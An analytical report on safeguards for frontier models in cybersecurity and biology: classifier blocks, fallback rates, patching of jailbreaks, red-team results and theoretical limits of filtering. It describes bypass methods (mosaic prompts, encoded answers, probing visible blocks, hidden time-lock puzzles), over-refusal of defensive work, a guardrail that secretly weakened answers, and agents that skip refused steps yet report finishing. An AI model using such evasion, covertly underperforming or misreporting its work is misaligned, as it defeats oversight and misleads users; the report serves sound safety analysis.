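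We can learn much less from them about ordinary requests with dual-use output. If a developer had a model write 1,000 variants of the requests in the Amazon report, most would be requests to fix code, so a classifier trained to block them would learn to block software maintenance. The developer could add harmless coding requests to the training data, but many of them would closely resemble the requests it wanted to block. This may be why Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 caused more wrong blocks in routine coding, while the classifier in Peng and colleagues' experiments caused hardly any.

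Later systems produce more realistic examples. Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker that targets an AI agent during a task. It can follow up on partial success, or return to an earlier point and try something else. It succeeded on 84% of 100 harmful cyber goals, with 256 queries for each goal, compared with 54% for an older automated method. The researchers trained their monitor on the resulting conversations, so it learned from long sessions with tools as well as from single prompts.

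A quick patch is useful only if the developer learns of the bypass in time. Peng and colleagues think quick patching suits attacks that require many exchanges, because the developer has a chance to notice and respond. It is much less effective if a single answer can do serious damage. Anthropic has opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for cyber bypasses of Fable 5, and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

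The same process can also make a classifier less strict. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this let the company release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise filter. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts to comment. They produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

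### Visible and invisible blocks

Filters are broad partly because users can see when they have been blocked. Fable 5 originally had one guardrail that, when it detected a request about developing advanced language models, made the model's help less effective without telling the user. Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic agreed to change this the day after launch. These requests now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did.

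Anthropic explained why it originally chose an invisible safeguard: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said an invisible safeguard could target requests more narrowly, which allowed a quick release with very few requests wrongly blocked.

The reasoning is plausible. If a notice appears every time the classifier blocks a request, an attacker can gradually learn where the boundary is by changing the wording until the notice disappears. The developer can compensate with a wider safety margin, but the classifier will then wrongly block more requests. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the guardrail was active, which is slower and less reliable.

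Some of the visible filters were very broad at first. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the question soon worked normally. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might have more requests wrongly blocked while Anthropic refined its classifiers against new threats.

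However, invisible blocks would be a poor way to reduce wrong blocks in security work. A programmer who asked for a security review and unknowingly got a weakened one might conclude that the code was safe. After a visible block, the programmer at least knows to use another model or ask a colleague. Other users complained more generally about trust. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Understanding AI, called any model that secretly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned".

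### When a block points to a flaw

A visible block may also be a sign of problems in the code that a user submitted, according to *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026. Although the guardrails are meant to hinder attackers, defenders can interpret this signal and act on it. CrowdStrike calls this "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery".

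Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 are meant to let the model find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not very complex ones that normally only top experts can identify. If a classifier applied this rule perfectly to requests for a code review, it would block a review only when the code contained one of these complex flaws. A user whose request was blocked would then know that the code had a serious flaw, but not where it was or how to exploit it.

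Real classifiers make many mistakes, so a block is weaker evidence of a serious flaw. Suppose that 5% of files contain a serious flaw, and that a classifier blocks reviews of 60% of those files and 10% of the others. A block then raises the chance that a file has a serious flaw from 5% to 24%. If the developer widened the safety margin so that the classifier blocked 90% of the flawed files and 50% of the others, a block would raise the chance only to about 9%. A block would therefore reveal less about the file, but the classifier would block five times as many reviews of files without a serious flaw.

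A more accurate classifier blocks fewer requests by mistake, but each remaining block gives more information about the submitted file. Defenders could use that information to decide which files to examine by hand first. If the code is open source, an attacker could submit the same files and get the same information.

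## How much defensive work do the safeguards block, and has that fallen?

A block costs a defender something only if the task was legitimate and the fallback does it worse or later. Suppose a security team gives a model N legitimate tasks. Its losses are

finished work lost = N × b × (q_model − q_fallback)

time lost = N × b × t

where b is the share of tasks that the safeguards block, each q is the chance of completing a blocked task, and t is the delay that each block causes. With invented numbers, a team might send Fable 200 tasks a week and have 30% of them blocked. If Fable would have completed 80% of those and Opus 4.8 completes 65%, the team finishes nine fewer tasks. If each block takes ten minutes to notice and work around, the team also loses ten hours. A team whose software has no fallback set up gets a bare refusal, so q_fallback is zero and it finishes 48 fewer tasks.

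This compares Fable with a Fable that never blocks anyone, which was not available to the public. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the real alternative to falling back to Opus in 5% of cases was using Opus in all of them. By that standard, even a heavily filtered Fable helps defenders. The argument works well for the launch but less well for the June patch, because teams had already used Fable by then and each extra block took away something they had.

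### What the launch figure hides

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to Opus, but that figure averages over everyone who used the model. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a post from the cloud storage company Box, objects that "security teams are not a representative sample of sessions". If security work made up 2% of sessions and 90% of those fell back, while only 3% of other sessions did, the overall rate would be 4.7%. The rate could therefore be below 5% even if security staff could hardly use the model. A session with one block also counts the same as a session with twenty.

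Independent testers saw the differences between fields more clearly in the few days before the shutdown. The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals counted every refusal as a failure, Fable's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

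Early reports from practitioners were similar to the benchmark results, although benchmark questions differ from defenders' daily work and some require attacks that Anthropic means to block. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable's safeguards rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so rerouting that work was an error by the company's own standard. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", according to CyberScoop.

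### Refusals of defensive requests

Measuring b properly requires a set of requests that are all legitimate. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, an earlier collection of security tests for language models, included a "false refusal rate", the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Campbell and colleagues point out that its requests were synthetic. Their own prompts come from the student defence competition and are much closer to real work.

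The three models in their study refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, 6.6%. The differences between tasks were larger:

| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
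| Log analysis | 0% |

A team securing servers would have had almost half its requests refused, while a team that mostly reads logs would have noticed no refusals. The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they counted vague answers without usable detail as well as outright refusals. The rates therefore depend somewhat on what counts as a refusal.

The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained alarming words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained such words and that the comparison group was all the rest. Those 120 or so prompts would account for only about 37 of the 291 refusals.

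A second analysis also suggests that specific words were not the main cause of the refusals. The researchers tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored each method by how often it ranked a refused prompt above an answered one, where 0.5 is guessing. Attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together scored 0.572, while a numerical summary of each prompt's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models had apparently learned to avoid certain subjects that include much of defensive work, which a developer couldn't fix by deleting a few words from a list.

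The refusals came from the models' own training, without the separate classifiers that now do most of the blocking on Fable, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about Fable's. The study is more useful for its method, for which no developer has published results on a current model, and for its warning about automated agents. Unlike a student, who can reword a refused question, an agent responding to an intrusion at night may skip the refused step and report that it has finished.

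### Defenders' reports after the patch

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, a July 2026 post, Moussouris wrote of her prediction about the downside of a patch, "That is exactly what happened." Her evidence was Anthropic's admission that its safeguards blocked harmless coding and debugging requests. She added that defenders do such tasks every day, so these blocks affect them and not only other users.

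Moussouris's post gives no count of blocked tasks, and some of its examples are weaker. One is a question about bee flatulence that set off the biological weapons filter, a separate classifier from the one Anthropic had changed. She also recalls Anthropic's impractical early prototype, but nobody has reported that Fable's users as a whole face a refusal rate close to that prototype's. She was right about the direction of the change, since Anthropic said the same, but it remains unknown how much the change slowed defenders. She wanted to remove only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders and raise computing costs.

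The software blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that BridgeBench, an outside testing group, reran its tests on the returning Fable and found that the model was unchanged, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Other users had thought the model itself was less intelligent. The BridgeBench result is evidence that blocks reached demanding coding work after the patch, but it doesn't show how often defensive tasks were blocked before and after.

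The best-documented case of blocked work during an emergency is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, Bianco (2026) stresses that switching to an open model after the refusal delayed the response. Bianco does not say how long the delay was, but notes that Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it could switch faster than most organisations. A hospital's security team in the same position might have had no second model ready. In the formula, t therefore depends on who is asking, and it can be the largest part of the loss during a live attack.

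No model in the competition study refused a log analysis task, yet Hugging Face was blocked when it tried to have its logs analysed. The likely reason is that Hugging Face's logs were full of an attacker's real commands, while the students may have pasted in milder material. A test that uses milder examples could therefore miss the blocks that most hinder defenders.

Bianco argues more broadly that guardrails used to be worth accepting in exchange for a much better model, but that open models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. Attackers can use those models without any refusals. Bianco recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse and keep their own fallback. Such records would also supply the best data on b, since a team knows which of its requests were legitimate. Published complaints can't replace these records, because people tend to write about blocks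 only after a bad one.

### How much worse is the fallback?

For the flaws in Amazon's report, Opus 4.8 did as well as Fable, and a block caused little more than a delay. The models differ more on harder work. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test measures how many of 1,829 already public vulnerabilities a model can find. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Mythos therefore missed about 190 vulnerabilities, compared with about 342 for Opus.

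Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which was not in that comparison. Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5 and presumably finds fewer vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, so its score is a fair guide to what Fable 5.2 could do without safeguards. The vulnerabilities were public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

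Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the technical report released with them in September, includes results for other kinds of task. Together with the November test, these results suggest that the gap depends heavily on the defender's task.

| Test | Mythos | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovering 1,829 public vulnerabilities | 89.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 81.3% (Opus 5.5) |
| Finding a new flaw in open-source programs | 78.7% (Mythos 5.1) | 79.4% (Opus 5) |
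| Building a working exploit for Firefox 147 | 98.0% (Mythos 5.1) | 52.4% (Opus 5) |

In the second test, any score above zero counts as finding a flaw, for example by crashing the program. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were equally good at that. When Anthropic counted only attacks that took full control of a program, Mythos 5.1 succeeded on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4. So a team that wants flaws found and fixed may lose little by using a good fallback model, but a penetration tester loses a great deal. Opus 4.8 is a weaker substitute than either Opus model in the table. Its system card, quoted by CyberScoop, describes it as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" in cybersecurity.

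The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's tests of cyber ability that the company considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on such work. Anthropic presents this as a success because an attacker gets no more help from Fable than from the older model. But a legitimate penetration tester using Fable also gets no benefit from the newer model's additional skill.

A fallback model can also be easier to attack. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a file or web page so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. Security staff run this risk whenever they have an agent examine an intruder's files. In one of Anthropic's tests, which paddo describes, the safeguards on Fable 5.1 sent 64% of requests to a weaker model. All the successful attacks came through that model's answers, and none through the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1. The comparison is not quite fair, because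 the classifier had sent the weaker model the requests that looked most dangerous. Still, the user gets the weaker model when someone may be attacking.

The safeguards have also interfered with work unrelated to security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 technical tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the difference to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The two names refer to the same model, so little else could cause a real gap, but its exact size is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points.

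### Block rates since launch

Anthropic has announced several changes to Fable's safeguards since June. Every figure below is the company's own.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with the new cyber classifier | More wrong blocks in coding and debugging; amount not published |
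| August 7 | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The September and November reductions probably can't be combined to conclude that only 16% of the original cyber blocks remain, because they cover different sets of products. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic's September estimate of "around 60% fewer interventions per session" for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. The November figure comes from early testing across Claude Code, the claude.ai website and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. People may also have changed what they ask, and a security team that stopped using Fable in July, for example, would no longer contribute any blocks.

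The fall is nevertheless large, and it came in two successive releases. What it meant for defenders depends on which blocks disappeared.

### The biology precedent

Anthropic's description of its August retuning is the clearest public account of how it reduces blocks. The company rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. "Generally" allows for some additional misses, and Anthropic gave no rate for them.

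An 85% reduction in fallbacks to a weaker model mostly helped users in everyday health and education. Fable could now help someone interpret a laboratory result or understand a symptom, and it could do more for doctors and nurses. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so specialists gained little. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

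The same could happen in security. If most blocked requests come from ordinary programmers whose code looks suspicious, a developer can remove most of the blocks without helping anyone who analyses malware. Biology was also an unusually easy place to start, because the first filter had blocked almost everything. It is much easier to distinguish a question about cholesterol from one about growing a dangerous virus than to distinguish between two requests to examine the same code.

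The biology system's choice of fallback model would be easier to copy. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, which is newer than the Opus 4.8 that answers blocked cyber requests. A better fallback reduces the loss in quality from each wrong block, even if the number of blocks stays the same. But it also gives more help to attackers whose requests were correctly blocked, which may be why Anthropic has kept the older model for security.

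### A better filter or a looser rule

Fable 5.1 blocked less partly because Anthropic changed what it wanted to block. Anthropic began allowing all users to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still prohibited finding them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

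A classifier can apply this rule more easily than the one for Fable 5, which depended partly on how hard a flaw was to find, because source code is easy to distinguish from a binary. But the rule only roughly separates attackers from defenders. Attackers can download the source of any open-source program, and defenders sometimes have to examine commercial software whose source they can't get.

The new rule also comes close to permitting what Amazon's researchers did in June. When outside testers reported in September that Fable 5.1 had identified and fixed a vulnerability, Anthropic replied that its policy allowed this. It gave the same reply when another tester got the model to produce inputs that demonstrate flaws. Yet in June Anthropic had trained a classifier to stop very similar behaviour. So wrong blocks can fall without reopening the bypass partly because Anthropic decided that some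 of the behaviour it had blocked never needed blocking. This supports Moussouris's view of those requests more than it supports the idea that a good enough filter can separate attackers from maintainers.

Blocking also fell for work that the rule change didn't affect. Anthropic tested the safeguards on secure coding, fixes for known flaws and incident response, which its policy had always counted as benign. It took a sample of cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5. It still blocked more than Opus 5 and another current Claude model, Sonnet 5, because Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

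This design is better than counting blocks in Fable's own traffic, because people who had stopped asking Fable for security help could still be in the sample. Its weakness is that the language model judging the sessions will leave out any it finds ambiguous, and those are where wrong blocks are most likely. The test therefore probably understates wrong blocks for all the models, though it should rank them correctly.

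### Fewer wrong blocks or more misses?

A 60% fall in blocks can leave protection against harmful requests intact or weaken it. Suppose a classifier blocked 100 requests, 90 legitimate and 10 harmful, and after an update it blocks only 40 of them. If those 40 are 30 legitimate requests and all 10 harmful ones, the update has helped defenders without helping attackers. If they are 36 legitimate and 4 harmful, six more harmful requests now get through. Telling these cases apart requires a separate test on harmful requests, because the block count is the same in both.

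Anthropic published several such tests for Fable 5.1. Its classifiers scored perfectly on a set of prohibited and high-risk requests. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but a perfect score can't reveal a small loss of accuracy on harder ones.

Another test used an automated attacker, a language model without safety training that tried to get Fable's help with a cyberattack in a sealed environment. In each attempt, the attacker could call the guarded model up to 400 times, was told when a classifier had blocked it, and could go back to an earlier point. An automatic check then determined whether the attack had worked. Over eight runs per model, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5.

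Outside groups also tested the safeguards. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1. They found no universal bypass and got no working exploit from Fable alone, but they got four when a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. The security company 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could weaponize. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 chat queries, both dual-use.

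This is good evidence that Anthropic achieved the September reduction without giving up its protection against serious attacks. It is weaker evidence about whether misses rose slightly. It also applies only to help that the new policy still forbids, because a request that Anthropic has reclassified as acceptable no longer counts as a miss, whoever sends it.

Pogorelec reports Anthropic's judgement that Fable 5.2's robustness is unchanged, but gives no test results. Anthropic has a record of testing such claims, and the September results make this one plausible. But the second 60% reduction in wrong blocks should have been harder to achieve than the first, which had presumably removed the easiest ones. Results from the same automated attacker for both versions would help check the claim.

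In other releases, the two kinds of error have not always improved together. On cyber-related tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### The missing measurement

Published block rates can't be compared before and after the June patch. The launch figure predates the patch and covers all sessions, while the later figures are percentage reductions from a level that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 is expected to make fewer wrong blocks than Fable 5 did "at launch". If that means June 9, wrong blocks were expected to be below their pre-patch level by September, but if it means the July relaunch, the comparison starts from a level that the patch had already raised.

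Even then, the reductions put a rough limit on the lasting damage. After a 60% fall, there would be fewer blocks than before the patch unless the patch had multiplied them by more than 2.5. If the November reduction came on top, that multiple would have to be more than 6.25. An increase that large seems unlikely across all of Fable's users, but is conceivable for teams doing malware analysis or detection work. According to paddo, a user in Anthropic's verification programme still called Fable unusable for writing detection rules in September.

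## Can a whole class of bypass be closed, or only the reported one?

A developer that says it has closed a bypass may mean only that the reported prompt no longer works. It may mean that variants fail too, such as rewordings or the same trick with a different request. Most ambitiously, it may mean that nobody can find any bypass of that kind. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5 covers the technique in Amazon's report, so it supports only the narrowest claim.

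### What would count as proof

A test of the reported prompt has to repeat it many times, because a model's answers vary. If the prompt still succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a bypass works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail drops to about 5% when n reaches 3/p. So 300 failures in a row are good evidence that the success rate is below 1%, and 30,000 in a row are good evidence that it is below 0.01%. A developer can automate such a test cheaply.

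The same arithmetic works for variants only if the test variants resemble the ones attackers will use. For Astra, half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of bypass attempts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. But attackers keep whichever variant came closest to working and improve it, so a good test needs an attacker that adapts. It also needs a count of wrongly blocked requests, because a model can score higher by refusing more overall. OpenAI notes that this may explain some of the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family.

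No number of failed attacks can show that a whole class of bypass is gone. Showing that requires an argument about how the system works. For example, rewriting the image parser in a language that checks lengths automatically prevents all the bugs caused by missing length checks. The nearest equivalent for a guardrail is to remove something that every bypass in the class depends on.

OpenAI tested Astra for all three kinds of failure by rerunning old bypasses, trying systematic variations on them and searching for new techniques. Neither the previously reported cyber bypasses nor the variations produced a successful attack on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the old bypasses no longer work and fairly good evidence that their variants don't either, although a variant that got only minor help from the model would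 not have counted as a success. The search for new techniques found more bypasses that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards to counter them. These finds show that undiscovered bypasses remained after the earlier rounds of patching.

### Can a filter judge every program?

Several mathematical results suggest that a developer cannot fully guarantee that a whole class of bypass is closed. Each result depends on assumptions about what the filter can read or how much computing power it has, and a developer can sometimes change those conditions.

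*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filters that check for a pattern, such as a list of banned words, from filters that judge meaning. A malware filter has to judge meaning, because whether a program is malware depends on what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can judge this correctly for every program.

No filter can always determine whether a program would do damage. For any harmless program A, someone could write a program B that runs A and then, if A ever finishes, deletes the user's files. B does damage only if A finishes, so a filter that always classified such programs correctly would also determine whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that in general.

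Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have finite memory and limit the length of questions and answers. They cite virus detection as evidence that judging programs is hard in practice too. But the theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter that blocked everything it couldn't verify would miss nothing, though it would also block much harmless code. Anthropic makes a much milder version of this choice with its safety margin.

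Their second result does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any code a user describes, and that a coded version of a harmful answer counts as harmful when the user can decode it. Any text could be a coded version of any other, if the writer and the reader have agreed on the code. A filter that reads only the answer has no access to the code, so it can't rule out that even a cake recipe encodes a harmful answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a consistent filter of this kind must permit every answer or none.

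The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on actual attacks. A code designed to turn one particular cake recipe into a working exploit would have to contain most of the exploit already, so an attacker who had it wouldn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that attackers usually need a code they can choose without knowing the answer in advance. General-purpose encryption meets that need, but its output tends to look like gibberish, which a filter can block.

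The result also applies only to filters that read the answer without the question. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both, so it can see any instructions for encoding the answer. Glukhov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the instructions may themselves be a program and that running it may be the only way to find out what it does. That makes filtering harder, but a developer can still block instructions that have no plausible legitimate use.

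### Harmful goals in harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues make a simpler argument that is more worrying for cybersecurity. A malicious program can consist of parts that legitimate programs also need, and someone who knows how the parts fit together could request each one in a separate conversation. They call this a mosaic prompt. Even a filter that judged each conversation perfectly would allow every part, because each is harmless on its own.

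The argument assumes that the attacker can assemble the parts. Someone who can design malware and needs help only with routine functions is already fairly skilled, which limits how much the model adds to their abilities. But Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model might supply the overall design too. Another model might also do some of the work, as when Trajectory Labs' testers used a weaker model alongside Fable 5.1.

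Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, since that field has long dealt with problems it can't fully solve. Its usual tools include controlling access and monitoring what users do over time. OpenAI has adopted some of this for Astra. It assesses risk over a whole operation or campaign, and its monitoring of accounts it considers high-risk now uses more context from across conversations.

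Splitting a task into many exchanges can also make it harder for the attacker. OpenAI argues in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort would grow exponentially if each exchange needed its own bypass.

How much guardrails slow an attack depends on what happens after a block. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and the guardrails stop half of all attempts at each step. If the attacker can retry a blocked step, the attack takes about 100 attempts on average. If any block forces the attacker to start again from the beginning, it takes about 2⁵⁰, or a million billion, attempts. Real attackers can usually save their progress, so the number is likely to be much closer to 100 unless blocks lead to bans. With a universal bypass, the attacker doesn't need even these retries because the same added text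 works at every step, which is why OpenAI gives universal bypasses priority over narrow ones.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Developers could try to avoid the limits of filters by training the model to behave well whatever anyone asks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that this is not enough if training only makes bad behaviour rare. They treat a model as a mixture of two components:

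P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Training makes α small. But a prompt changes how much weight each component has, because the model continues a text in the way that best fits what came before. Text that P₋ would be more likely than P₊ to produce shifts weight towards P₋.

The shift adds up quickly. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components differ enough for each sentence of such text to favour the bad one by at least a fixed amount, β, on average. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component are then roughly

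(α / (1 − α)) × e^(βn)

The exponential eventually overtakes α, however small α is. The next table uses invented values of α and β to show how many sentences it takes to reach even odds.

| Starting weight of the bad component (α) | Shift per sentence (β) | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 | 14 |
| One in a trillion | 1 | 28 |
| One in a trillion | 2 | 14 |

Making the bad behaviour a million times rarer only doubles the prompt's length. The last row matters because Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs that a common kind of safety training makes bad behaviour more distinct from good. If so, training lowers α but raises β, which cancels some of the benefit. They also prove, under a further assumption, that putting fixed instructions to behave well before the user's prompt gives only limited protection.

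The theorem leaves several defenses open. It doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, which is the aim of unlearning. It covers only the model, so a separate classifier could still stop the prompt or the answer. A developer could also limit the length of prompts. With the values in the first row, a limit of ten sentences would keep the bad component's share to about 2%. But a coding model has to accept long files, so this limit would make it useless for much defensive work. The mixture is also a simplification. The paper's experiments on open LLaMA models give it some support, but a model trained to reconsider its answers may not shift between components so smoothly.

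### Filters with less computing than the model

A classifier has to use much less compute than the model it protects, or few developers could afford to run it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in compute can leave some bypasses that the classifier can't detect, however much it is trained.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. These puzzles are quick to write but take a set amount of computing to solve. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The proof hides a puzzle in the many arbitrary wording choices of an ordinary prompt, and the puzzle's solution is a harmful instruction. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model can't solve it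 or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem depends on the standard but unproven assumption that such puzzles exist. It also concerns a model that Ball and colleagues designed for the purpose, which looks for hidden puzzles and follows what it finds. They concede that this is contrived, but point to the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a kind of flaw that people had also considered artificial. This is a fair warning, but one example can't show how often contrived flaws become real. No result in the paper implies that Fable or Astra has this weakness.

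Ball and colleagues also consider filters that read the answer, and their theorem for these covers even filters with more computing power than the model. But in the proof they choose what counts as harmful, using a measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult. This most closely resembles cases where the damage becomes clear only after someone has acted on the answer.

The paper concludes that filters can't guarantee safety without access to the model's internal workings. Some deployed safeguards have that access. The probes that Anthropic and Google developed read the model's activations, and OpenAI began using a similar system with GPT-5.6. If a model had to solve a puzzle before it could obey a hidden instruction, some trace of the solution would have to exist in its activations. The paper's theorem leaves open whether a simple probe would recognise that trace.

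### How quickly official testers found bypasses

None of these theorems shows how hard it is to find a bypass in a real product. The best public evidence of this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested several developers' safeguards and built a bypass for Fable 5 within hours.

In April 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a universal bypass took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked. There was therefore no independent evidence that even the reported bypass had stopped working.

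AISI and OpenAI repeated the process several times for GPT-5.6, released in July. AISI reported bypasses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI tried again. It found universal cyber bypasses in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and counter the bypasses AISI had reported, but it had not closed the whole class, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

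Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read OpenAI's exact policy and the safety monitor's written reasoning, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would presumably need much longer than a few hours, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer. But there are far more outsiders, and they can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. It tested the best universal bypass from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the bypass text and 83.6% without it, so this disguise, unlike many, barely weakened the model. With the safeguards on, the bypass succeeded on 10% of tasks at first. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it succeeded on none,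 but that result covers only this one attack.

OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards, but acknowledged that they could also get in the way of harmless users. Its monitoring system still caught only 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of cyber examples, leaving the rest for other layers to catch.

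The results for Astra in September look better. Four private testing organisations found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. But the card describes no safeguard testing by AISI, which had beaten the safeguards on both earlier models. Astra may well be harder to bypass, since its training also makes it resist far more attempts, though the change of testers makes it difficult to say how much harder.

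The trade-off is easier to see in biology. The testing group SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should have, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

AISI did test Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later in the year, but for a different purpose. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers attacks on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in, but AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show whether those safeguards can be bypassed. It does mean that a universal bypass of these models could unlock far more dangerous help than one of GPT-5.5.

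### Patching an exploit or redesigning the safeguard

Some bypasses share a cause that a developer can remove. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal bypass that government testers built by encoding harmful exchanges so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic decided to "fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture to address the underlying vulnerability class" instead of training the classifiers on that one encoding. Other attacks used ciphers and substituted characters, and Anthropic says its improved systems can recognise disguised content whatever the encoding.

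That claim covers a whole class of bypass, but Anthropic published no test results with it. The same post reports that the testers had recently used an automated system to turn a weak bypass into an effective universal one, and that Anthropic was still using that finding to improve its safeguards. So the redesign may have closed one route to a bypass, but others remained.

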